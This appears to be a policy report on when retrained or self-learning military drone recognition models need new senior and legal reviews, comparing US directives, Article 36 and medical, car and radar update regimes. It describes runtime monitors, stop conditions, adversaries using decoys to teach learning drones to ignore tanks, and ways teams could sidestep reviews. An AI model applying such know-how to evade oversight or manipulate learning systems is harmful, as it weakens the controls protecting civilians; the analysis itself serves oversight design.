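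In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason and the expected duration, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). *The NDAA* recommends a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, since it could otherwise continue for years without Congress looking at it again. A waiver could get one tire update to the front quickly, but a force that updates every week would need either a very broad waiver or frequent new ones.

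### Applying the rules to tanks with tires

The table applies the directive to several versions of the tire update. The answers are interpretations of the text, because the Pentagon does not publish its decisions.

| Change | New senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to recognize tanks with tires on them, and a pilot picks every target | No | The drone is semi-autonomous |
| The same change on a drone that picks its own targets and has approval for use against disguised tanks | Probably not | The targets are the same, and officials expected disguises |
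| The same change on a drone whose approval assumed undisguised tanks | Arguably yes | The expected countermeasures have changed |
| The model also learns to attack supply trucks, which the approval did not cover | Yes | The intended targets have changed |
| A patch lets a piloted drone pick its own target when the link fails | Yes | The drone becomes an autonomous weapon |

Two drones with the same software could therefore have different review requirements, depending on what officials wrote when they approved each one. A team can avoid some later reviews by describing many possible disguises in its first application. If officials also approve a range of changes in advance, the team may avoid more.

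The directive's use of the word "algorithms" is also ambiguous. Retraining changes the model's weights but may leave the network's design and the training method the same, so an engineer could argue that the algorithm has not changed. A tester could argue that it has, because the drone now responds differently to thousands of images.

The requirement for a new senior review applies only to modified weapons, so a change by the enemy doesn't trigger one. If the enemy puts tires on its tanks, for example, a force needs no new review to keep using a drone model that now fails, but it might need one if it repairs the model. The directive does require monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more tests. Even so, a program manager who wants to avoid senior review has a reason to keep the old version.

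The most important exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Most of the Ukrainian drones described earlier would be exempt if the United States operated them, because a pilot picks the target before the software takes over.

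Some defensive weapons, including those that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones from attack, are also exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too, provided they follow a separate policy. A jammer that learns to counter unfamiliar radars might qualify for this second exemption. The kind of military system best suited to on-device learning may therefore also face the fewest senior reviews.

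The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. A reconnaissance drone can therefore receive a new recognition model without review under the directive, even if the model's mistakes could lead artillery to fire on a tractor.

An exemption depends on how a force uses the weapon, and a small software change can end it. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its category. The last row of the table shows a drone modified in this way without new hardware.

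### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. The directive dates from 2012, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The deadline was September 3, but as of early December no updated directive appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, since Congress requires a briefing within 30 days of any change but does not require public notice. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to when retraining requires a new review.

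NSPM-11 has no rule on retraining, but parts of it affect updates. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier would therefore need approval to push a new model to the Army's drones, although the memorandum does not define a material modification. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including systems already in service.

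The administration argues for speed on the grounds that earlier governments slowed AI adoption with unnecessary bureaucracy while competitors kept building autonomous systems with little regard for oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents faster adoption as compatible with robust, controllable systems and clear accountability. In a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes as a response to an acquisition system that has not kept pace with technology.

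This argument is strong in the case of the tires, because soldiers whose drones miss disguised tanks are in danger every day that a corrected model waits for approval. But the danger comes from the length of the wait, so the argument supports faster reviews at least as well as fewer reviews. It also largely leaves out the risk that a hurried update could pose to civilians and friendly troops.

Senator Ruben Gallego raised that risk in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. His six questions included how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that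 NSPM-11 also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

Gallego also described how an enemy could benefit from such an accident. US forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory. An enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon so that it kills people in the host country, hoping that its government will expel the Americans. He cited no case of this happening, but the enemy would need to cause only one serious mistake. A slow review would give testers more time to find the weakness before fielding, but it would also leave a known weakness unfixed for longer if the drones were already in use.

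*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the directive's existing review process into law. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Reviewers could use both to check whether an update had changed a weapon's behavior. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

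The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon and gives it a year to update the directive. But it would extend the policy further, to AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The rules might then cover the retrained model in an unarmed reconnaissance drone, or an update to software at headquarters.

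CSIS similarly argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, should be treated as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors a more limited update to the existing definitions. A broader definition covers more software, and each added piece has its own update cycle.

The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) failed a procedural vote on July 14, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to take it up. If the Senate's text became law, the Pentagon could no longer loosen the review process just by reissuing its directive, but a rule that turned out to be too slow would also be harder to correct. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. They also note that the Senate draft does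 not address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip a review in an emergency.

### When the law treats a modified weapon as new

Directive 3000.09 is a policy that one government can rewrite, but the legal review of weapons is based on a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds the states that joined the protocol, including Ukraine, Russia, China and the United Kingdom, but only a few states are known to have regular review programs.

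The United States has not joined the protocol. McKee and Colclough note in their Lieber Institute article that most lawyers do not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty too. But the US began reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and the Pentagon's own rules require these reviews.

Article 36 does not define "new". States that conduct reviews generally also review modified weapons if the change could matter legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews. Changing how a drone finds its targets could make it a new weapon, but repainting it would not.

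Pentagon Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under the more specific US Army Regulation 27-53, the original legal opinion is no longer valid if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The National Security Law Division, a central Army office, must then review the weapon again.

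The tire update does not change the drone's intended use, which is still to destroy tanks, but changes in the drone's effects are harder to judge. Suppose the old model marks one tractor in 1,000 as a tank and the new one marks one in 200. If the drones encounter 10,000 tractors, the number marked as tanks rises from 10 to 50. On a drone that picks its own targets, a lawyer could reasonably call that a substantial change in effects. But a lawyer told only that the model "now recognizes tanks with tires" would not know about the extra errors. Deciding whether to hold a legal review may therefore require the same tests that the review would examine.

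Legal reviewers have traditionally asked whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. For a piloted drone with a small warhead, updating the recognition model would rarely change the answers. A drone that selects its own targets does part of the work that the law on targeting assigns to people, so reviewers also have to ask whether it can distinguish a military target from a civilian one.

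There is no agreed error rate for that judgment. Some armed forces require a soldier to have "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, but this standard does not translate directly into how many tractors a model may mistake for targets. Without a number, one reviewer might accept a retrained model and another reject it on the same evidence. A state could compare the new model with a trained soldier looking at the same images. But soldiers can often look again or ask someone else, while an attack drone in its final dive may have less than a second to decide.

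### Weapons that learn between reviews

On-device learning makes it much harder to time a review. A lawyer can examine a model retrained offline before anyone installs it, but a drone that changes its own model in flight may behave differently an hour after the review.

Many legal scholars favor repeated reviews after fielding because, for most learning systems, it is impractical for a review before fielding to cover everything the system might later learn. Reviewers would have to predict every scene the drone could meet, every trick the enemy could try and how the model would respond to each.

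Repeated reviews create a legal problem because Article 36 is meant to catch an unlawful weapon before a state uses it. If a drone learns something on Monday and attacks on Tuesday but isn't reviewed until Friday, it has fought for three days with unreviewed behavior. One solution is for each review to cover both what the system does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The reviewers then have to be confident that it won't learn anything else before then.

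That condition limits either the time between reviews or how much the system can change. Suppose a detector can lower its confidence threshold by up to 0.01 per flight. The threshold starts at 0.50, and tests show that the detector distinguishes tanks from tractors well enough down to 0.40. The next review must take place within ten flights, or two days if the drone flies five times a day. If engineers instead prevent the threshold from falling below 0.40, the detector stays within the range that the reviewers approved, and this deadline no longer applies.

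A threshold is a single number, but a method such as Tent changes thousands of values at once, and reviewers cannot predict what the whole model will do from a limit on each value. A short trial would not be enough either, since models that adapt well at first can collapse later. Resetting every drone to its reviewed version before each flight would limit the review to what a drone could learn in one flight, but the drone would also forget any disguise it had learned to recognize on the previous flight.

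Drones that learn separately diverge, so each would need its own review, which would be difficult in a large fleet. Drones could automatically report their changes and trigger a review when those changes passed a limit. But a drone cut off by jamming can't send its report, so it would also need to stop learning when it reached the limit.

A force would need far fewer reviews if it did not have to review every learned change. Some legal scholars separate optimization, in which a system gets better at a fixed goal without adding legal risk, from new behavior. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle has optimized its shooting. If it learns to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, it has adopted new behavior, even if it destroys more tanks. A change that creates a new kind of risk to civilians or increases an existing risk requires a new review.

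A drone that learns to recognize tanks covered with tires may also start marking scrapyards as tanks, which increases the risk to civilians. The change can still look like optimization because the goal is still to find tanks. Neither that goal nor the number of tanks the system finds shows whether the risk has increased. The force has to test the changed model on scrapyards and tractors to find out, so distinguishing optimization from changes that increase risk may save legal work without saving much testing.

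Engineers could apply the distinction in advance by letting a drone learn to hold fire in more situations but never to attack new kinds of objects. That would keep most learned changes on the legally safer side. However, it would not help with the tires, since the drone would have to learn to attack something it now ignores. An enemy could also use decoys to teach the drone to ignore real tanks, which would break no targeting rule but could make the drone useless.

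Under a stricter view published by the ICRC, if a weapon changes how it works by learning after activation, that change would invalidate its earlier legal review. On this view, a later review can't make up for the time between the change and that review. The two positions are closer if the earlier review already covered the change, as with the detector that can't lower its threshold below 0.40. They differ most for open-ended learning, which the stricter view would in effect rule out unless a new review came before each use.

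Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for weapons that learn after fielding. It applies the senior review to modified versions that differ substantially, and does not specify whether a person or the system itself must have made the modification. Officials could therefore apply the review to learned changes if they noticed them.

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed classing some self-evolving weapons as unacceptable. It listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, work without human involvement throughout a mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon seems to need all five features to fall in this class. If so, a drone that learns in the field but can be switched off would not be classed as unacceptable, and the proposal would prohibit few weapons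 that any army is likely to want.

Neither position would stop Ukraine or Russia from retraining models offline every week, because people decide what to install. But the positions could affect on-device learning.

The UN talks had produced no binding rule on learning weapons when governments met again in Geneva in March 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to strengthen safeguards, shortly after the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on the military use of its models. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that a growing number of states and organizations want international regulation or a ban. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so any participating government can block an agreement.

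### Moving reviews closer to the front

McKee and Colclough, both US Army officers, accept the need for legal reviews but want to change who conducts them. In their Lieber Institute article, they call the Army's central process a "single point of failure" that can't keep pace with tactical innovation. They propose three remedies:

1. **Start reviews in the unit.** A brigade's legal adviser could draft a preliminary review while soldiers experiment with a weapon. More senior lawyers would give final approval as the weapon matures, and lower levels would receive more authority during combat operations.
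2. **Delegate some decisions to the theater.** Washington could review the basic system once, and lawyers at the regional command could then review modifications to it. The Army would also define more precisely when a modification is substantial.
3. **Speed up the central office.** A streamlined board could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort the requests.

In the earlier model of the race, a team that retrains only after its drones begin to miss tanks leaves them exploitable for two weeks out of every six, or 33% of the time. If a central legal office then takes four weeks to review the retrained version, the drones stay exploitable for six weeks out of every ten, or 60% of the time. If a lawyer near the front reviews it in two days instead, the figure is about 36%. The review times are invented, but they illustrate that a force can keep the review and still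 avoid most of the delay.

Lawyers near the front can also find out things that a distant office may not know, such as whether farmers are still working in the area, whether the enemy uses civilian trucks and whether pilots check the model's suggestions. A modification that is reasonable over an empty minefield may be unacceptable over a village two kilometers away.

The main objection to having brigade lawyers do a preliminary review at the front is that they may lack the skills and evidence to judge the software. They can read a description of a new model but can't inspect its weights for a tendency to mark tractors as targets. The central office has the same difficulty, but it can more easily call on specialists and laboratories. A preliminary review would therefore work best if each update arrived with its test results, including results for civilian vehicles.

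Commanders may also put pressure on the brigade's legal adviser. The adviser works beside a commander whose soldiers are dying because the drones miss tanks, and would find it difficult to refuse the update even if the evidence for it were poor. Requiring final approval from a lawyer outside the brigade would reduce that pressure but bring back some of the delay. As a compromise, the Army could let the brigade use the update for a few days while the second lawyer considers it, but only on drones whose pilots confirm every target.

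Local decisions can also conflict. If one brigade's lawyer accepts a model and the next brigade's lawyer rejects it, drones running different models may fly over the same road. A shared record of decisions would help. It would also give the Army examples of what counts as a substantial change, which the Pentagon's senior reviews do not provide publicly.

Small changes can add up without any lawyer noticing. Suppose each weekly update makes the model 10% more likely to mark a tractor as a tank. Reviewers may not consider any single update substantial, but after ten of them the error rate is about 2.6 times as high. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each version with the one that last passed a full review, as Directive 3000.09 does, rather than with last week's release. Local lawyers would need the test results for that older version, even if it left service months ago.

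Moving the Army's legal review would not remove the other sources of delay. An autonomous weapon that differs substantially from its approved version would still need review by the three senior officials in Washington, and every update would still need testing. Moving the legal review could help much more for a semi-autonomous drone, which needs no senior review.

McKee and Colclough do not settle when retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics should require another legal review. To decide, the Army would need a threshold for what the new model does as well as a description of what its engineers meant to change, because two models trained to recognize the same tires can produce very different results on tractors.

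## Approving a range of changes in advance

Reviewers could approve a range of future changes once, along with the tests and limits that apply to them, instead of judging every update separately. A retrained model within that range would still have to pass the tests but would not need a new review.

### Allen's proposal for retrained weapons

Gregory Allen suggested this for autonomous weapons in 2022, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Under the policy of that time, a weapon in senior review had to meet 11 requirements on top of the ordinary legal, safety and ethical ones, and no part of the Pentagon had even tried to get one through. Allen warned that if every retraining meant another review, a formidable barrier could become an insurmountable one. He wanted the officials to settle three matters in the original review:

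- whether the process for producing new training data is acceptable
- whether the test procedures can establish that an update is robust and reliable
- which new features would require another senior review

In the tire example, the officials would examine how the team collects and labels pictures of disguised tanks and how it tests a new model, instead of examining each week's model.

The Pentagon has publicly adopted only part of this. Its 2023 directive lists the kinds of difference that require a new senior review, which partly addresses Allen's third point, but the list is the same for every weapon. The directive has no procedure for approving a data process or a set of tests to cover later versions, though it doesn't appear to forbid one. A modified weapon needs a new review when it falls outside the scope of the original approval, so officials could define that scope as a range. They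 may already have done so in secret. The directive's pending rewrite could make the practice explicit.

### Threat data for radar warning receivers

Air forces have long updated electronic warfare equipment in a similar way. A radar warning receiver has core software that measures incoming signals and a separate file that describes known radars. Specialists on the ground can replace the file while the software stays the same:

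1. An aircraft records a signal that matches nothing in the file.
2. Analysts identify the radar and decide whether a new entry is worthwhile or whether advice to pilots is enough.
3. Engineers write the entry, which gives a range for each measurement, such as frequency and the time between pulses, and the response the aircraft should make.
4. A laboratory plays the new signal and many old ones into a real receiver, to check that it identifies the new radar and still recognizes the others.
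5. Ground crews load the file onto the aircraft.

The software, the file format and the list of possible responses are fixed in advance. Each new file needs laboratory evidence. If the receiver can't measure what distinguishes the new radar, or the jammer can't produce a suitable response, engineers have to change the software or hardware, which requires much longer testing.

Threat data are easier to approve than a neural network because people can read them. If an engineer adds an entry for an enemy radar that transmits at 9.3 GHz, near the frequency of airliners' weather radars, the engineer can see at once that the entry needs another measurement to tell the two apart. A retrained neural network has no readable entries to compare, so reviewers who approve a range of retraining have to rely much more on tests.

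### Medical software that keeps changing

Retraining on new data can improve software that finds disease in medical images, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To deal with retraining, the agency suggested predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress put them into law in 2022, according to FDA slides. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorized plans in all three of its approval routes.

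FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first lists a limited number of specific changes. It then describes the data, retraining, tests and pass marks for each one. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. The product's intended use stays fixed, so a plan could cover retraining a skin-cancer detector on data from more patients but not teaching it to diagnose a different disease.

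The manufacturer must test each new version on data not used in training, generally from different hospitals, and compare it with both the original product and the latest one. If the new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release that version. The manufacturer can test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

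A manufacturer usually needs a new application if it makes a significant change that isn't in the plan, doesn't follow the prescribed method, or wants to alter the plan itself. Breaking the plan generally makes the product illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. A brigade that skips a test because it is under attack would face no comparable outside authority.

The FDA is also willing to consider software that updates itself or that adapts differently at each hospital. It advises manufacturers to set clear boundaries for automatic changes. A drone that learns in flight would need boundaries too, such as the 0.40 minimum for its detection threshold.

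The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, warns that these plans make applications slower to prepare and harder to review. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) suggests that a manufacturer worried about delaying its launch can submit the plan with its first change instead of with the original product. A drone force could similarly start with drones whose pilots pick every target, then seek approval for a range of changes when it first retrains the model.

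### How car regulators approve an update process

Allen compared his idea with how the global car industry handles software updates. The main example is UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021 and applied by the European Union and Japan. An authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, trace how one system depends on another and check that an update suits each vehicle it goes to.

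For each update, the manufacturer also has to determine whether the change affects anything that authorities examined when they approved that type of car, such as the brakes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update without consulting the approval authority. If it does, the authority has to decide whether the existing approval still holds. A car that receives updates by radio must be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if installation fails.

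The manufacturer thus decides first whether the authority needs to see an update. That works fairly well when engineers can trace which functions a change affects. They can't do this with a retrained model, and a drone company would have a strong incentive to conclude that its new model changes nothing important. Numerical limits, such as a maximum number of tractors marked as tanks, leave less to the company's discretion.

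### The Pentagon's new software instruction

The Pentagon already approves processes instead of versions in one area, cybersecurity. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction from the Department of War (DoW), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on August 31, and it took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

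The instruction covers nearly all Pentagon software beyond early research and prototypes. It tells teams to treat testing and security checks as "continuous activities, not final gates" and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Officials authorize and monitor the automated system that builds, tests and delivers software, which then generates evidence for each release. Operational testers are to accept automated results that are realistic enough.

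Several of its rules would suit a drone's recognition model. A team must set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them while the AI is in use. A person must approve any change that AI makes to code critical for safety or security. Software must have ways to recover from a bad release, and teams must still undergo periodic cyber tests that the government runs independently.

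However, the instruction doesn't specify how far a model may change before an autonomous weapon needs another senior review. A team could follow it, produce a tested model in two days and then wait months for the three officials in Washington to complete that review. Its cyber tests also check for ways to break into a system, which doesn't cover physical disguises that could fool the model, such as tires placed over a tank.

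Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in *Software-Defined Defence*. They write that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software and AI on board must change in days or hours. They work at fortiss, a research institute in Munich that hopes to supply some of the solutions. Their roadmap schedules demonstrations for 2027 to 2029 of incremental certification, which would let authorities certify a system step by step as it changes. Tests of the whole approach under real operational conditions would follow by 2030.

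### Limiting the harm from a bad update

Even good tests will sometimes pass a bad model, so a plan also needs ways to limit what that model can do and to detect it quickly.

The monitor described earlier can block an action the learned model proposes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of this technique, called shielding, among the defenses that apply when a system acts. Besides keeping a drone inside a set area, a monitor could check a target's size. If a camera's view is 60 degrees wide and 1,920 pixels across, one pixel covers about 30 cm at a distance of 500 m. A tank 7 m long spans about 23 pixels and a tractor 4 m long spans about 13. The monitor could therefore refuse any attack on an object less than 6 m long, even if the model classifies it as a tank with full confidence.

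The rule needs a good estimate of distance. With an estimate 20% too high, the tractor seems 4.8 m long and the monitor still protects it, but with one 20% too low, the tank seems 5.6 m long and the drone refuses a valid target. A tank is only about 3.5 m wide from the front, so a drone approaching from that direction would also refuse it until the drone had flown around to the side. The rule also doesn't protect a bus.

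**A parallel trial** runs the new model on live video while operators continue to rely on the old one. Reviewers check only the cases where the two models disagree. If reconnaissance drones film 10,000 vehicles in a week and the models disagree on 2% of them, a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each image can check those 200 in 1 hour 40 minutes, instead of 83 hours for all 10,000. However, reviewers won't see a tank that both models mistake for clutter, because the models agree on it.

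**A staged release** gives the new model to a few units first and halts if a stop condition fixed in advance is met. Suppose the first stage lasts 60 attacks, with pilots confirming each target. The table gives the chance of a halt if the stop condition is one wrong lock, and if it is two.

| True rate of wrong locks | Halts after one | Halts after two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 4% |
| 2% | 70% | 34% |
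| 5% | 95% | 81% |

Halting a release after the first wrong lock in sixty attacks would needlessly stop a quarter of the releases whose true wrong-lock rate is 0.5%. Waiting for a second would let through two-thirds of those with a rate of 2%. Sixty attacks can expose a terrible model but can't rule out rarer mistakes. If a pilot can still call off an attack after a wrong lock, waiting for the second one may be acceptable. On a drone that attacks without confirmation, the first should be enough to halt the release.

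A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In continuous assurance, engineers revise this argument with every new version of the system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it applies to, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on. When a part changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. For example, a team that retrains the recognition model has to repeat the tractor tests but can keep its results for the radio and the monitor.

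The savings are limited because the tractor tests are the expensive ones. Srivastava has not tested the method in practice, and its worked example is an invented customer-refund system. But one of its rules is useful to any force that relies on a monitor: a safeguard counts only after someone has shown that it works when the system really fails. To check this, a team could install a deliberately bad model that marks every tractor as a tank and count how many attacks the monitor allows.

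### A plan for the tanks with tires

The following plan combines these elements for a drone that has already passed senior review. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed change | Retraining the existing network. The monitor, flight code and network design stay the same. |
| Data | Video from the force's own drones, with two people labeling each new disguise and at most 20 images of any one object |
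| Target classes | Tanks and other armored vehicles, as originally approved, under any disguise that doesn't imitate a civilian vehicle |
| Finding tanks | The model finds at least 20 disguised tanks in 30 new scenes. |
| Sparing civilians | It marks at most 3 civilian vehicles as targets in 3,000 separate scenes. |
| Total change | On a fixed set of ordinary scenes, at most 5% of its answers differ from those of the version that passed senior review. |
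| Signatures | The head of the data team, a tester from outside the team and a legal adviser |
| First stage | 60 attacks, with pilots confirming every target |
| Stop and rollback | After two wrong locks on civilian or friendly vehicles, units return to the last accepted version and receive a warning about what it misses. |
| Expiry | Three months |
| Outside the plan | New target classes, new sensors, a new type of terrain, learning in flight, or removing a pilot's role |

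The pass mark for disguised tanks is fairly easy to meet. A model that finds 70% of them has a 73% chance of passing, while one that finds only half has a 5% chance. But if a team keeps retraining and retesting a model that still finds only half, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40% after ten attempts. The plan should therefore allow only two attempts per disguise before outside testers step in, and every failure should stay on record.

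The civilian test is stricter. If a model makes three mistakes in 3,000 scenes, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.26%. A model with a true error rate of 0.05% would pass 93% of the time. If the plan allowed no mistakes, it would fail 78% of the time, and the force would reject many good updates.

Drones can enforce part of the plan by rejecting any version that doesn't have all three signatures. The tester's signature matters most, because the data team wants to release its work and the legal adviser can't judge a neural network without the test results.

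Rolling back the update protects civilians, but it leaves soldiers with the old model, which misses tanks with tires on them. A commander may prefer to keep the new version and have pilots confirm every target until engineers find the fault. The plan could permit this, since requiring confirmation adds human control.

### How small changes add up

A series of individually acceptable updates can produce a weapon that the officials would not have approved. IMDRF recommends assessing all the planned changes together as well as one by one, and monitoring their cumulative effect afterward. The drone's plan addresses the cumulative effect by limiting total change to 5%. If each update changes 1% of the answers and none change back, the sixth update exceeds the limit and triggers a full review. At one update a week, that would happen well before the plan's three months are up.

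The 5% limit may be hard to meet. In the image networks described earlier, training a second copy from a different random start switched 10.4% of the answers between right and wrong. A team that trained from scratch might therefore exceed the limit on its first update. It could stay within the limit by starting from the old weights and penalizing answers that differ from the old model's.

But those methods are the most likely to preserve old weaknesses. The updates that worked best against newly designed disguises changed what the model relied on, and those that add a thermal camera or a new network design fall outside the plan. A pre-approved range therefore favors small fixes over deeper ones. A force would need to make small updates within the range every week and also put a redesigned model through full review a few times a year.

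### An enemy who knows the limits

Medical and car regulators can assume that a passed test will mean roughly the same a month later, because patients and pedestrians don't try to fool the systems being tested. Sofia and colleagues accept that civilian engineering methods were not designed for contested conditions, and they call for adversarial testing as one of the first steps in adapting them.

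An enemy who learns the range of approved changes can choose a disguise outside it. Suppose Russian crews stop using tires and build the outline of a grain truck around each tank. To find these tanks, the drones would have to learn to attack things that look like grain trucks. The plan excludes that, so the update goes to full review and the disguise works in the meantime. The delay is a military disadvantage, but a hurried update in this case could kill farmers. The force can reduce such delays by keeping the range secret and by preparing reviews for the most likely disguises before they appear. Until the review ends, pilots can examine grain trucks themselves.

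The enemy could also exploit the stop condition. If attacks on decoys counted as wrong locks, two plywood tanks would be enough to send every unit in the first stage back to the old model, so the plan counts only locks on civilian and friendly vehicles. Crews should still report decoys, since a model that attacks too many of them wastes drones, but a person should decide how to respond.

Fixed tests have a similar weakness. KataGo learned to beat known attacks and still lost to new ones, and a drone model could likewise pass all 30 tire scenes but fail against a tarpaulin. The plan could give a team of soldiers two days to fool each new version with whatever they can find in a barn. Their success would be a reason to hold the update only if the new version were clearly easier to fool than the old one. The old version may be just as easy to fool, and it also misses the tires.

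Some of the precedents do involve a thinking opponent, such as the hackers who adapt to the Pentagon's cyber defenses. Threat data are closer to the drone problem, because enemy radar operators change the signals that the receiver has to recognize. They also save some signals for wartime, so a threat data file that passed every laboratory test can fail on the first day of a war. Air forces still approve changes to the file separately from changes to the aircraft. They can do so because a bad entry usually leaves a pilot with no warning or a false one, and the pilot still decides what to attack. A pre-approved range for retrained models is easiest to justify on drones where a person also makes that decision.
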